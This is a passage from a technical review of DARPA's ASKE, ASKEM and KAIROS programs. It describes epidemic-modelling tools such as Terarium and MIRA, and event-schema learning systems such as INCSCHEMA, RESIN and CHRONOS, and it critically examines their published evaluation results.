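Galois worked on making national COVID-19 models useful to local officials. A forecast for a whole country may be little help to a county deciding how many ventilators to buy. According to DARPA, Galois researchers worked with government officials to adapt national models and data to local conditions, using information on an area's population, geography and social behavior. Local planners could then judge which models best estimated demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators. DARPA didn't name the places or report the forecasting errors before and after the adaptation, so its account shows that officials worked with the tools but not whether the forecasts improved.

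In the same announcement, published on 6 December 2021, ASKE manager Joshua Elliott said that the program's tools had extended an existing epidemic model with additional dimensions and states 50 times faster than the best manual methods, and had built a new model in another field 8 times faster. The announcement doesn't specify who did the manual work, how many people took part, or whether the resulting models were as accurate.

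Four days earlier, the agency had given a lower figure for ASKE in the ASKEM solicitation, which listed the project's results beside targets for the new program:

| Task | ASKE result | ASKEM phase 1 target | ASKEM phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract an accurate model from papers or code | not measured | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
| Extend or modify a model | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | more than 200 times faster |
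| Build a simulator from a model | not measured | 50 times faster | more than 200 times faster |
| Repeat these tasks after handing over to a new owner | not measured | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
| Variables in an extracted model | tens | hundreds | thousands |

The 10x and 50x figures may come from different tasks, but neither document explains the difference. Both are rough, since DARPA defined "10x" as cutting work from "days to weeks" to "hours to days", and "50x" as cutting it from "weeks to months" to "hours to days". The first entry matters more, because ASKE had not measured how quickly its tools could extract an accurate model from papers and code, which was the purpose of AutoMATES.

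Software should have its largest advantage in tasks like adding dimensions to an epidemic model, because it can generate 420 transitions as easily as six, while a person has to write and check each one. The 8-fold figure, for building a new model, is probably a better guide to what a modeler would gain from the tools in ordinary work, though it also comes without a description of the test.

### ASKEM's teams and tools

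DARPA divided ASKEM into four technical areas, which follow the path from a published paper to a forecast:

1. Knowledge discovery and curation. Teams extract text, equations, tables and code and link them to one another. One group included the University of Arizona, where AutoMATES began, and the companies Lum.ai and SIFT. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a team led by the University of Wisconsin-Madison also worked on this area.
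2. Modeling. Teams build software that composes, splits and compares models and keeps them up to date. Harvard Medical School was one performer. The University of Florida, the University of Colorado Denver and the Topos Institute formed another team.
3. Simulators. Teams turn a model into a working simulation, fit it to data and run it. Julia Computing, the University of Pittsburgh and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led or formed the teams here.
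4. A workbench. Uncharted Software and Jataware combine the other teams' tools in one program with a visual interface.

The program had two 21-month phases. The first focused on accuracy, speed and ease of maintenance. In the second, DARPA wanted the tools to work in more fields and on larger models. Its example of a very complicated model was one of an epidemic with four disease states, eight demographic groups and 50 US states, or 1,600 variables. The teams worked on both viral epidemics and space weather (the sun's effects on the space around Earth) so that the tools would suit more than one science.

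The workbench is called Terarium. DARPA ASKEM's guide to it, *Integrated HMI System*, describes a typical sequence. A user uploads a paper, and Terarium extracts a model from the equations, along with parameter values and policies such as vaccination. The user can rename or remove states, split the model by location or age, fit it to recorded cases and compare the likely effects of different policies. A diagram records each step. One illustration in the guide shows an epidemic model, with added states for exposed, hospitalized and dead people, fitted to COVID-19 data from Los Angeles County.

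Terarium also connects to Funman, which uses a satisfiability check to look for mistakes and physically impossible predictions. The check determines whether any values within the permitted ranges meet every stated condition. A hospital planner could use it to find out whether any transmission rate between 0.2 and 0.3 keeps the number of infected people below 100. If none does, the plan or one of the conditions has to change. Like the age-group types, the check covers only conditions that somebody has written down.

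MIRA, Harvard's main contribution to the second area, compares models and changes their structure. DARPA ASKEM describes it as a set of templates tied to an ontology, which is a standard catalog of concepts and their relations. A template describes a general kind of process, such as one group of people turning into another. If one modeler writes I and another writes "Infectious", both terms link to the same catalog entry, so a program can line the two models up. According to MIRA's documentation, it can read models in several formats, including Petri nets, systems of equations and the exchange format that biologists use. It also reads a representation that the ASKEM teams shared. DARPA ASKEM's *ASKEM Model Documentation* defines the core of the modeling framework in mathematics, so that it does not depend on any one programming language.

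Terarium uses neural models for much of the reading. Crouch (2024), in *AI and LLM-Assisted Scientific Modeling in Terarium*, writes for Uncharted that a language model turns users' requests into code and extracts concepts from papers. The installation guide includes a step for supplying an OpenAI key. Terarium therefore combines neural and symbolic parts in the same way as the digit-adding program, and a misread number affects every later step. According to Crouch (2025), in *Terarium Highlighted in Science*, Pascale Proulx, a managing partner at Uncharted, said a key challenge was showing the results so that researchers could check their accuracy.

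### Evaluations without published results

DARPA designed much stronger tests for ASKEM than it had for ASKE, planning five evaluations by an independent team from a federally funded research center. In the first, at month 6, the evaluators would extract equations from code and papers by hand and record how long it took. The ASKEM teams would then do the same job with their tools. The evaluators would also rewrite and extend models by hand, and measure accuracy against historical data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A similar evaluation at month 12 would add space weather.

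The larger assessments, at months 18, 31 and 40, were to cover the whole process from a new question to a working model and compare results with and without ASKEM. One sample problem used the CDC's ensemble forecast, which combines many teams' predictions, as a benchmark. Forecasts made with ASKEM's tools, one to four weeks ahead, had to beat the ensemble every week and improve over time. The evaluators also planned to test whether the tools could explain a result and update a model from new papers. Published results would have shown whether the symbolic tools saved time without losing accuracy.

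DARPA doesn't appear to have published the results of ASKEM's independent evaluation. Its program page, *ASKEM*, describes the program's aims and what it will achieve "if successful", but gives no measurements. Uncharted's *Integrating Human Expertise and AI Capabilities* announces a "systematic evaluation" of Terarium in epidemiology, but doesn't give the number of modelers, the tasks, the time they took or the errors they made. Uncharted built Terarium, so its study can't replace the independent one. There is no public figure for how much time ASKEM saved or how many mistakes it prevented.

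A smaller test of a related idea, *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026), does have a published design. In 50 sessions covering five modeling tasks, an AI agent based on a language model used Epydemix, an open-source library for epidemic models. The agent either called the library's Python code directly or worked through an added layer that made it write each scenario in a fixed form, checked the scenario, and then ran it with tested code. On most tasks the layer reduced the number of turns, the amount of text the agent generated and the cost. The exceptions were cases where the layer used more resources to make individual results reproducible.

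Gozzi and colleagues' result suggests that a checked, explicit specification can make a language model cheaper to use for this kind of work. The study did not test ASKEM's tools or human modelers, and turns, text and cost do not measure forecast accuracy.

### How ASKEM ended and what people still use

The Terarium code repository became read-only on 7 April 2025, after more than 4,000 recorded changes, according to a notice on DARPA ASKEM's *Terarium*. Shephard Media reported that Uncharted's contract was due to run until January 2026, and the notice doesn't include a reason for the earlier date. Anyone can still copy the code, but further work would have to happen elsewhere. Uncharted was still promoting Terarium in December 2025, when it reported that the journal *Science* had featured it.

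The leader of the Harvard team still offers MIRA as open-source software, and Gyori Lab's *MIRA* credits ASKEM with funding it. Some epidemiologists also use the typed approach. *Applied Category Theory for Modeling* reports that a team led by Nathaniel Osgood, who helped lead Canada's COVID-19 modeling, makes extensive use of StockFlow, which builds epidemic models from parts. Osgood's team also helps develop StockFlow, and the report comes from advocates of the method, so this is limited evidence of wider demand. Neither DARPA nor Uncharted has named a health agency that based a decision on Terarium.

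In 2025, DARPA asked outside organizations to describe their tools for simulating disease outbreaks, including the data and measures they used to assess whether a model was accurate and reliable.

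## KAIROS: building a library of event schemas

ASKE's teams could start from models that scientists had already written as equations or code. Few such models exist for a riot, a coup or a car bombing, so the KAIROS teams first had to create schemas, the symbols that their software would reason with.

DARPA's *Generating Actionable Understanding of Real-World Phenomena with AI* (2019) credits the psychologist Jean Piaget with first defining schemas, in 1923, and describes them as units of knowledge that people use to organize events into familiar stories. In the 1970s, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wrote schemas for computers and called them scripts. Their 1975 definition, which KAIROS researchers still quote, was "a predetermined, stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation". A script for a restaurant meal, for example, contains ordering, eating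 and paying. If a story mentions only that a man ordered soup and paid, a program with the script can infer that he probably ate it.

DARPA's example was a trip to the grocery store. The purchase schema contains an action (payment), roles (buyer and seller) and a rule about order (the cashier scans the items before the buyer pays). The roles let a program work out who ends up with the groceries and who ends up with the money.

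The purchase schema shows why DARPA thought it impractical either to write schemas by hand or to learn them from labeled examples. The schema fails on an online purchase, where the buyer pays before anyone packs the goods, and its author can't anticipate every such variation. A program could learn the variations from examples, but someone would have to mark the participants, the steps and the order of the steps in a great many articles.

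DARPA wanted software that would find small events in large amounts of data, group similar ones, and then generalize (turn many purchases into one purchase schema), compose (join several schemas into a longer one) and specialize (adapt a schema to a particular field). C4ISRNET's *DARPA's plan for AI to understand the world* (2019) reported that DARPA would split the program into four technical areas, with several awards in each of the first two and one in each of the others. The agency did not promise detailed forecasts. According to The Sociable, the amended solicitation ruled out predicting who would win an election, though a system might predict that there will probably be a winner once voting is over.

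### A schema as a graph

Schank and Abelson's scripts were sequences. KAIROS researchers wanted schemas to be graphs, because several things can happen at once and the same person can take part in many of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Future is not One-dimensional*, give a formal definition in work that KAIROS helped fund. They begin with an instance graph, which describes one real complex event, such as a particular bombing in Kabul. It has two kinds of node, events (e) and entities (v), where an entity is a person, organization, place or thing. It has three kinds of link:

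- ⟨eᵢ, eₗ⟩ means that event i comes before event l.
- ⟨eᵢ, a, vⱼ⟩ means that entity j plays role a in event i, such as the attacker in an attack.
- ⟨vⱼ, r, vₖ⟩ means that entities j and k have relation r, for instance that a square is part of a city.

A schema graph has the same form, but each node is a type rather than a particular event or entity. The bombing becomes "Attack", and the man who carried it out becomes "Person". The types came from a fixed list supplied by KAIROS, with 67 event types, 24 entity types, 46 relations and 85 roles. A schema built this way can't contain an event whose type isn't on the list.

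Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Domain Hierarchical Event Schema Induction by Incremental Prompting and Verification*, dropped the fixed list and described each event in a short sentence. They also added sub-events, which take place within the time and space of a larger event. A small schema for a disease outbreak might look like this, with several steps taken from their examples:

| Step | Participants | Comes after | Part of |
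|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infection | pathogen, patient, place | | spread |
| 2. First symptoms | patient | 1 | spread |
| 3. Transmission | pathogen, patient, second patient | 1 | spread |
| 4. Medical visit | patient, doctor, hospital | 2 | care |
| 5. Medical history | patient, doctor | | step 4 |
| 6. Treatment | patient, doctor, hospital | 4 | care |
| 7. Report of cases | hospital, health agency | 4 | response |
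| 8. Search for the source | health agency, pathogen | 7 | response |
| 9. Disinfection (optional) | health agency, place | 8 | response |
| 10. Vaccination (optional) | health agency, residents | 7 | response |

The patient in steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 is the same person, so a program can infer the infection from an article that mentions only the treatment. In step 9, the agency disinfects the place where the infection happened in step 1. The steps are only partially ordered. Transmission can happen before, during or after the medical visit, so step 3 has no link to step 4. Infection comes before the visit, but the two need no direct link because their order follows from the links between steps 1, 2 and 4.

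The table can't show that some events exclude each other. A patient might recover or die, but not both, so a schema needs a special mark for mutually exclusive alternatives. Zhang, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Schema Induction*, criticize some early learned schemas for being simple sequences without such alternatives.

Most tests compare a schema with one that people made. Precision is the share of the schema's steps that match a step in the human version, and recall is the share of the human version's steps that the schema contains. If a program produced eight steps for the outbreak and six matched the table, its precision would be 75% and its recall 60%. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is 67% here.

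### The Schema Learning Corpus

The Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania group that produces language datasets, built the Schema Learning Corpus for KAIROS teams. *KAIROS Schema Learning Corpus Complex Event Annotation* (Chen, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes the human-labeled part, which covers 93 types of complex event in 12 domains, including civil unrest, disasters, legal proceedings and medical intervention. A second part contains a very large amount of unlabeled material in English, Spanish and Russian.

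For each of the 93 types, the consortium first wrote a profile with a description, a list of typical steps and their expected order. Annotators then searched the web for documents that showed those steps, and collected 3,431 web pages, 2,190 in English and 1,241 in Spanish. The pages included about 24,000 images and 1,472 videos.

In the first stage, the annotators went through 1,143 pages and marked the passage or stretch of video where each step appeared. In the second, they took 338 of these pages and labeled every relevant event and relation, who played which role, and when each event started and ended. About a tenth of all the pages therefore have full labels, or fewer than four per type of event.

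The corpus is a good source of example steps, but it doesn't contain 93 complete stories. For the profile on disaster relief, step 1 might come from an English video about a hurricane and step 2 from a Spanish article about an earthquake. The annotators also chose pages to fit the profiles, so the number of steps they found can't show whether a profile left out something important. Chen and colleagues wrote that the profiles describe how an event typically unfolds rather than every way it can.

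### Learning schemas from news reports

The first approach uses information extraction, in which software finds the events, people and places in a text and the roles that connect them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020) looked for recurring paths between two events. They assumed that two events belong together if the same person, place or thing takes part in both, or if their participants are related.

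The main example links the transport of people or equipment to an attack. One path runs from the transport to the government that organized it, then to a person who belongs to that government, then to an attack by that person. This path describes a country sending its troops to fight, and it appeared 31 times in the annotated news articles. A similar path, in which the attacker belongs to the place where the transport ended, appeared only twice, so it probably shouldn't be in the schema.

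Counting alone misses paths that are sensible but rare. Li, Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, PathLM, to estimate the probability of each node or link from those before it, as a language model does for words. A second classifier estimated how often two paths occur in the same story. PathLM added the two scores, with a weight of 0.3 on the second, and the schema kept the top 10% or 20% of paths.

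PathLM was trained on 529 documents and tested on 30 others, to measure how well its schemas covered the connections that human annotators had marked in the test documents. For connections three links long, PathLM's top 20% of paths reached an F1 of 36.1%, compared with 28.0% for ranking by frequency. For single links it scored 61.8%, almost the same as the 61.6% scored by a simple model of three-item sequences. Results were similar when software rather than people had labeled the training documents.

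The 30 test documents also supplied the paths that PathLM ranked, so the test measures how well PathLM picked out recurring patterns, not whether the schemas would fit new events. The schemas also did not put events in time order. Li, Zeng and colleagues found it hard to choose how general a type should be. For example, two events on the same street are probably related, but two events in the same country may not be.

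The 2021 model added time order and covered whole complex events. Li, Li and colleagues collected 6,399 documents about car bombings, suicide bombings, drone strikes and other explosive attacks. They treated all the news articles linked from one Wikipedia page as reports of one complex event, and extraction software turned each group of articles into an instance graph.

A neural network then learned to build such graphs one event at a time. If the graph already contains an attack, the network might add an arrest, with roles for a detainee, a jailer and a place. For each role, it either adds a new entity or reuses one already in the graph, so the detainee can be the attacker. It then adds relations between entities and links the arrest to earlier events by time. To get a schema, the researchers started the trained network with an empty graph and had it take the most probable choice at each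 step. A person can read and correct the resulting graph, but corrections don't change the network's weights, which hold the knowledge behind it.

Li, Li and colleagues compared the schemas for the four types of attack with human ones. The events matched fairly well, with an F1 of 59.7%, compared with 49.2% for a language model trained on sequences of events. The order of events matched much less well, with an F1 of 21.5% for two events in the right order and 7.8% for three, compared with 18.4% and 5.3% for the best rival methods. The score for whether the right participants connected two events was 10.7%, compared with 5.4% for the only rival that could represent such connections.

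Extraction caused some of the errors. Li, Li and colleagues classified these and found that 43% concerned the order of events, 34% were missing events, and most of the rest were failures to recognize that two mentions referred to the same event or participant.

The human schemas were also an imperfect standard. There was only one for each type of attack, though a different schema could be just as reasonable. Three specialists drafted each schema after seeing the most frequent sequences in the extracted graphs, so their choices weren't independent of the software. To limit this bias, two linguists revised the drafts without seeing those sequences.

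*Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020) raises the more basic objection that correlation isn't enough to identify a script, because events can often appear together without one leading to the other. News reports of outbreaks may often mention press conferences, for example, but a press conference doesn't cause the next infection. The paper proposes keeping event pairs in which one event causally affects the other. In its tests, including some with human judges, the results came closer to people's idea of a script. Most KAIROS methods for learning from news still relied on which events tend to occur together.

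### People writing schemas with software help

Another approach, taken by the LESTAT project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, was to have people write the schemas and use software to speed them up. According to *Learning Event Schema Temporally and Transmodally (LESTAT)* (Freedman, Hedges and colleagues, 2024), the team wanted to develop a process in which language software supplements a person's background knowledge, and to use it to build a repository of schemas. Each schema describes its steps in plain language and links them to Wikidata, a public database in which every concept has its own identifier.

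The links matter because people describe the same step in different words, such as "refugees flee" and "refugees ran away". If both phrases link to the same Wikidata entry, a program can treat them as one step, much as MIRA does with the names in epidemic models.

Zhang and colleagues describe a related 2021 tool, Machine-Assisted Script Curation, in which people and a language model worked on a schema together in real time, though the people still supplied most of the content. Zhang and colleagues also warn that schemas written entirely by hand can be inconsistent because people view the same concept differently. A larger library makes this worse because it needs more authors.

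The accuracy of human-curated schemas is hard to measure because researchers usually use them as the reference for scoring other schemas. One comparison suggests that they can be incomplete. In *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction*, Dror, Wang and Roth (2022) had a language model write documents about a type of event and then extracted schemas from those documents. In most of the scenarios they examined, evaluators judged these schemas more complete than human-curated ones. A more complete schema isn't necessarily more accurate, though, since it may include steps that rarely happen.

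### Asking a language model

Dror and colleagues still needed extraction software to read the invented documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues removed that step as well, reasoning that a large language model has already learned from its training text how events usually unfold. Their system, INCSCHEMA, uses OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to build a schema in three stages.

1. **Listing the main events.** INCSCHEMA prompts GPT-3 to list the major events in one part of a scenario, such as the spread of a disease. It includes three relevant news passages in the prompt and tells GPT-3 to base its answer on them, so that the answer fits more than one real outbreak.
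2. **Expanding the list.** For each event, it prompts GPT-3 for related ones, for example with the question "What happened during 'cases increase'?" It drops a proposed event if the schema already contains a similar one, if the text mentions a specific name, number, place or date, or if GPT-3 answers that the event doesn't belong to that part of the scenario.
3. **Checking the links.** It takes every pair of events in the same part and works out whether one comes before the other or is part of it.

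The third stage was the most difficult. GPT-3 tended to answer yes both when asked whether event A happened before event B and when asked whether it happened after. The researchers instead asked three simpler questions: whether A starts before B, whether it ends before B, and whether it lasts longer than B. Explicit rules turn the answers into links between events. For example, taking a medical history counts as part of a medical visit if it doesn't start before the visit, ends before the visit does, and is shorter. INCSCHEMA also asks the questions in both directions and averages the probabilities of the answers.

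The rule for sub-events checks time but not purpose, so a press briefing held during a hospital stay would count as part of the stay if both events were in the same part of the schema. Finally, the software looks for loops, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, and removes links until no loops remain. This guarantees that the order is consistent, but not that it is correct.

Li, Zhao and colleagues compared INCSCHEMA with GPT-3 writing the whole graph in one attempt. They used two sets of human schemas, RESIN-11, which covers 11 scenarios, and their own ODIN, which covers 18 others:

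| Test set | Method | Event precision | Event recall | Event F1 | Time-order F1 | Sub-event F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESIN-11 | One attempt | 80.0% | 30.7% | 41.8% | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| RESIN-11 | INCSCHEMA | 39.7% | 49.3% | 41.7% | 13.5% | 38.9% |
| ODIN | One attempt | 85.2% | 35.2% | 47.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| ODIN | INCSCHEMA | 45.1% | 72.1% | 53.3% | 28.1% | 48.5% |

INCSCHEMA found more of the events in the human schemas, but more than half of the events it produced were poor matches for any in those schemas. The stepwise method's clearest advantage was on sub-events, where generating the whole graph in one attempt did badly. The relation scores cover only events that the software could match to an event in the human schema, so they don't count the links of missing events.

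RESIN-11 is the fairer test because its schemas were written without reference to automatic results, whereas the ODIN schemas began as INCSCHEMA's own output, which annotators then corrected. The paper's headline gains, 7.2 points in time order and 31.0 in sub-events, come from ODIN. On RESIN-11 the gains were 2.3 and 26.9 points, and INCSCHEMA was no better at events overall.

A variant without the news passages scored 2.6 points lower on ODIN events. Asking about order directly, rather than through the three questions, lowered the time-order score by 4.6 points. On a third dataset, of short everyday scenarios with about five events each, generating the whole schema in one attempt worked about as well as INCSCHEMA, so the stepwise method helps mainly with large schemas.

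People also found INCSCHEMA's schemas easier to understand, rating them 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for those from DoubleGAE, a method that learns from extracted graphs. When they wrote a short story from part of a schema, they used 90% of the events from INCSCHEMA and 80% of those from DoubleGAE. These results measure readability, not accuracy, because people can also write a good story from a wrong schema. INCSCHEMA's speed is more impressive. It produces a schema for a new scenario in under an hour, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues estimate that methods based on extraction need months to collect data and retrain their software.

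Gunjal and Durrett (2023), in *Drafting Event Schemas using Language Models*, similarly found that language models achieved "moderate recall" against two existing sets of schemas. Recall improved when the researchers combined answers from several prompts and several attempts. They saw the results as drafts for people to refine.

### How much people had to correct

Zhang and colleagues measured the work that remains after a language model has written a draft. In their system, GPT-3 proposes steps, turns each into a subject, verb and object, and links them by time and by part. A person can change the result at every stage. The testers were language-processing researchers who had written schemas by hand but hadn't used the system before. They built five schemas:

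| Scenario | Steps accepted | Links added or removed | Steps matched to the catalog | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | 11 of 12 | 8 | 5 of 12 | 15 |
| Ordering food in a restaurant | 7 of 8 | 0 | 3 of 10 | 10 |
| Finding and starting a job | 10 of 10 | 7 | 3 of 11 | 11 |
| Obtaining medical treatment | 10 of 10 | 3 | 6 of 12 | 10 |
| Corporate merger | 12 of 12 | 16 | 9 of 12 | 14 |

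The testers accepted 50 of the 52 proposed steps, but the researchers did not count rewording, so some of the accepted steps may have needed edits. The links needed far more work, with 34 changes across the five schemas. The restaurant schema, a simple sequence, needed no changes to its links, and the merger schema needed the most. For fewer than half of the steps, the software's top three matches from a catalog derived from Wikidata included a suitable entry.

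INCSCHEMA drafted about 53 events per scenario for ODIN, and the schemas average 33 after annotators corrected them. The annotators could add, remove, rename and reorder events, so the difference suggests that they removed many. They could also check the schemas against news reports of real events, which takes longer than judging whether a list looks sensible.

Both tests used versions of GPT-3 that are now several years old, so the error rates may not apply to current language models. As in the earlier work on extraction, the software usually proposed plausible events but was much less reliable about how they fit together.

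People can delete a wrong link without retraining anything, as with EMMAA's statements, but missing steps are harder to spot. After the software had drawn the graphs, Zhang and colleagues' testers added or removed only one event across all five schemas. The testers were experts in language software, not in evacuations, medicine or corporate mergers, so they could easily have overlooked a step that a specialist would expect.

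## KAIROS: finding and predicting events with schemas

An analyst can use a schema library only with software that connects it to the news. *RESIN* (Wen, Lin et al., 2021) describes a KAIROS system that extracts and tracks events across documents, languages and media. *RESIN-11* (Du, Zhang et al., 2022) extends the system to 11 kinds of newsworthy event and adds predictions. Researchers at the University of Illinois and several partner universities built both systems.

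To see how the steps fit together, suppose an analyst has a dozen English and Spanish news items about the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, one of the events in KAIROS's first evaluation. Some of the items include photographs or video.

### From news items to an event graph

RESIN first transcribes any recorded speech with Amazon's transcription service. A neural model then marks the events and entities in each sentence and the links between them. In a sentence such as "Police arrested a man in Manchester", it should identify an arrest and link it to the police, the man and the city.

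Journalists often spread these details over several sentences, so another neural model processes the whole document. For each event it receives a template with blanks, such as "___ transported ___ in ___ from ___ to ___", and fills in what it can find in the text. RESIN keeps the participants that either model found.

RESIN then merges mentions of the same person or event across documents. For example, one article may refer to "the bomber" and another to Salman Abedi, who carried out the attack. RESIN compares the documents two at a time (66 pairs for twelve documents), treating each pair as one long document, and then combines the results. Two written rules correct the neural model. The first prevents RESIN from merging two mentions that it has confidently linked to different Wikidata entries. The second merges two mentions of a bombing that share several participants, because the typical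 bombing schema contains only one explosion. This rule works for Manchester but could fail for the 2016 Brussels attacks, where reports of separate explosions may give the same city and attackers.

RESIN then puts the events in order, using two neural models that estimate which of two events came first. Both were trained on English text, so RESIN translates the Spanish articles beforehand. It also uses event orders that are common in the schema library. This helps when a report is vague about timing, but the extracted order then depends partly on the schemas that RESIN later compares it with.

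For video, RESIN samples one frame per second and checks it for 12 types of event. It links an event in a picture to one in the text if the types match, the participants don't conflict, and the picture and the sentence are similar enough. A photograph can therefore add a participant that no article mentions.

### Choosing and filling a schema

The result is an instance graph of the bombing, and RESIN has to find the schema that fits it best. The 2021 version arranged the events of each graph in a single line and looked for the longest sequence the two lines had in common. Suppose the schema runs detonation, injury, investigation, arrest, charge, but RESIN mistakenly puts the arrest before the injury and extracts detonation, arrest, injury, charge. The longest common sequence then has three events instead of four, because it can include the injury or the arrest but not both.

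Du and colleagues replaced this with a search for the set of matches that gives the highest value of

Σ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ − c·Q(X)

Here Xᵢⱼ is 1 if the software matches event i in the news to step j in the schema, and 0 otherwise. Aᵢⱼ measures how similar their names are, Q(X) counts the pairs of events in the wrong order, and c is the penalty for each such pair. If all four names in the example match perfectly, keeping all four matches gives a score of 4 − c and dropping one gives 3, so the software keeps them all if c is below 1. Because A measures similarity, an "explosion" in the news can also match a "detonation" in the schema.

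Wen and colleagues tested the 2021 system on 11 complex events described in 139 documents, with 1,213 images and 31 videos. It extracted 3,180 events and filled 958 of the 1,738 steps in the schemas it chose, or 55%. The count doesn't measure how many steps it filled correctly. A step could be empty because the event never happened, no article mentioned it, or the software missed it.

RESIN-11 has a larger schema library, and its disease-outbreak schema alone contains 102 events. Du and colleagues drafted the schemas with GPT-3 and had people correct and extend them using Wikipedia and news reports. In one example, GPT-3 had left out how people discovered the disease. Because the schemas began as GPT-3 drafts, they are a weaker standard for judging INCSCHEMA, which is also built on GPT-3.

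### How errors multiply

Du and colleagues reported a score for each component of RESIN-11. On English text, the scores were 64.1% for finding events, 84.8% for merging mentions of the same event, and 81.7% for putting events in order. The matching step found 63.2% of the correct matches.

A rough calculation shows what such scores can do in sequence. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Treat each score as the chance that a component handles a given event correctly, and assume that the mistakes are independent. The chance that RESIN-11 finds an event, merges it, orders it and matches it correctly is then

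0.641 × 0.848 × 0.817 × 0.632 = 0.28

or a little over one in four, although no single component scores below 60%.

The real figure could be higher or lower. The scores come from different datasets, and most of them combine missed items with false ones, so they aren't true probabilities. Repeated news coverage helps. If three articles each give the software an independent 64.1% chance of finding the event, its chance of finding the event at least once rises to 95%, which raises the overall figure to 42%. But if all three articles copied the same agency report, the software may well miss the event in all of them for the same reason. More articles also give the software more chances to extract events that never happened.

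Participants are harder to extract than events. For participants, Du and colleagues reported scores of 49.7% in English and 46.0% in Spanish. In the digit-adding program, the network only had to read two pictures before the rules were applied. But RESIN-11 makes a long series of neural predictions before applying its schema, and the schema can correct only a few of them.

### Predicting the missing steps

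Once the software has matched the news to a schema, the unmatched steps are candidates for prediction. Suppose the Manchester graph contains a detonation, injuries, an investigation and an arrest, but no criminal charge. The charge might have gone unreported, or it might not have happened yet.

*Schema-Guided Event Graph Completion* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail a method that RESIN-11 uses. Two neural networks estimate whether a candidate event belongs in the graph, and the software averages their estimates. One network uses the candidate's neighbors in the schema. For example, the bombing schema has a victim's death next to the detonation and the evacuation, and the attacker's death next to the sentencing. The other uses the paths between the candidate and the events already found. A single link joins the detonation to the victim's death, but the path to the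 attacker's death runs through an investigation, an identification, an indictment and a sentence.

If the average is above 0.5, the software adds the event, copies its links from the schema and moves on to the next candidate, working outward from the events reported in the news. It treats each added event as part of the graph when it evaluates the next one, so one wrong prediction can lead to another.

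It also copies the links to participants, which can produce predictions that make no sense. Abedi, the attacker, died in the explosion, and his brother stood trial. If the software made Abedi the defendant, it would predict a trial that could never take place.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding a random 10% of the events in each graph and measuring how well the software restored them. The table gives the F1 scores for their method, the best competing method, and adding every event in the schema.

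| Test set | Graphs tested | Add every event | Best rival | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car bombings | 10 | 27.8% | 52.2% | 59.2% |
| Bombings with improvised explosives | 12 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 48.3% |
| Suicide bombings | 22 | 17.3% | 42.8% | 54.3% |
| Disease outbreaks | 6 | 6.1% | 41.2% | 45.5% |

In every test, the best competing method was a small neural network that received a list of event types without the links between them. The links therefore seem to help. The gain is large on improvised explosives but not convincing on disease outbreaks, because the disease-outbreak score varied by about seven points between runs and there were only six test graphs. Du and colleagues also report 45.5% for RESIN-11 on a dataset they call WikiEvents.

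The test measures gap-filling more than forecasting. Wang and colleagues hid events at random, so the software could often infer a hidden event from later ones. An arrest, for example, is easy to infer when the trial is still visible. The competing methods also chose their answers from the same schema, so the comparison shows that Wang and colleagues' method used a schema better than the others did, but not that a system with a schema outperforms one without.

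Wang and colleagues also randomly changed links in the car-bombing schema. Their method performed about as well even with half of the links changed. This is partly reassuring, because both software and people find links harder to get right than events. But it also means that the schema's ordered structure may matter less than its list of the events that usually occur in a bombing.

### Predictions that people found plausible

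IBM built a different KAIROS system, which Chang, Fokoue and colleagues describe in *CHRONOS* (2024). It handles English, Spanish and Russian. It chooses a schema by using a neural classifier to score every sentence against the name of every schema, then picking the schema with the highest average score.

CHRONOS makes predictions using a rule that a person can read. Each group of steps in a schema is labeled AND if all the steps should happen, OR if at least one should, and XOR if exactly one should. When the news matches some of the steps in an AND group, CHRONOS predicts the rest. For an oil spill in Mauritius, it predicted that people would identify lessons from the spill. It based this on related steps it had already matched, and cited a sentence about several countries helping Mauritius, which had activated its contingency plan.

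Chang and colleagues tested CHRONOS on 34 real events, including 15 they first saw after finishing development. It chose the right schema for 32. It classified the other two, both mass shootings, as bombings, and so made predictions about explosives.

Two people then judged whether each prediction followed naturally from the story, and Chang and colleagues counted it as plausible if at least one said it did. By that measure, every predicted event was plausible in six of the seven categories, and 78% were plausible in the seventh, which contained the mass shootings. The predicted participants were plausible much less often, with shares ranging from 25% for coups to 88% for hazardous spills even after the software had filtered out unlikely ones. In one coup, CHRONOS gave a country as the thing the plotters were planning.

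Plausibility is an easy standard to meet. Someone will try to learn lessons from almost any large oil spill, so an analyst gains little from that prediction. The judges also did not check whether it came true. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the predictions are common sense and that a system meant to guide decisions would need more demanding measures.

### The program's own evaluations

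DARPA arranged tests that could have answered these questions. *KAIROS Phase 1 Evaluation Source Data, Annotation, Assessment* (Chen, Tracey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which covered nine bombings or attempted bombings, plus two mass shootings added as a surprise. For each event, the systems received 10 to 15 documents in English and Spanish, some of them irrelevant.

The evaluators set two tasks. In the end-to-end task, the systems did everything from extraction to filling in a schema. In the "oracle" task, they only had to match a schema to a graph of events that people had labeled, with some events deliberately left out. Comparing the results could help show whether a failure came from extracting information from the news or from the schemas.

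People judged the output of the end-to-end task. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Assessment Data Included in this Release*, they first decided whether a filled schema described the right complex event, and stopped if it didn't. They then compared its events and participants with a human-made reference, and checked whether the documents supported any relevant extras. The consortium told them to be "lenient but principled" and to give credit where they could. They judged only two filled schemas per complex event for each combination of systems, starting with the events in which a system had most confidence, and did not judge all of those events. Scores based on these judgments would probably overstate the systems' performance.

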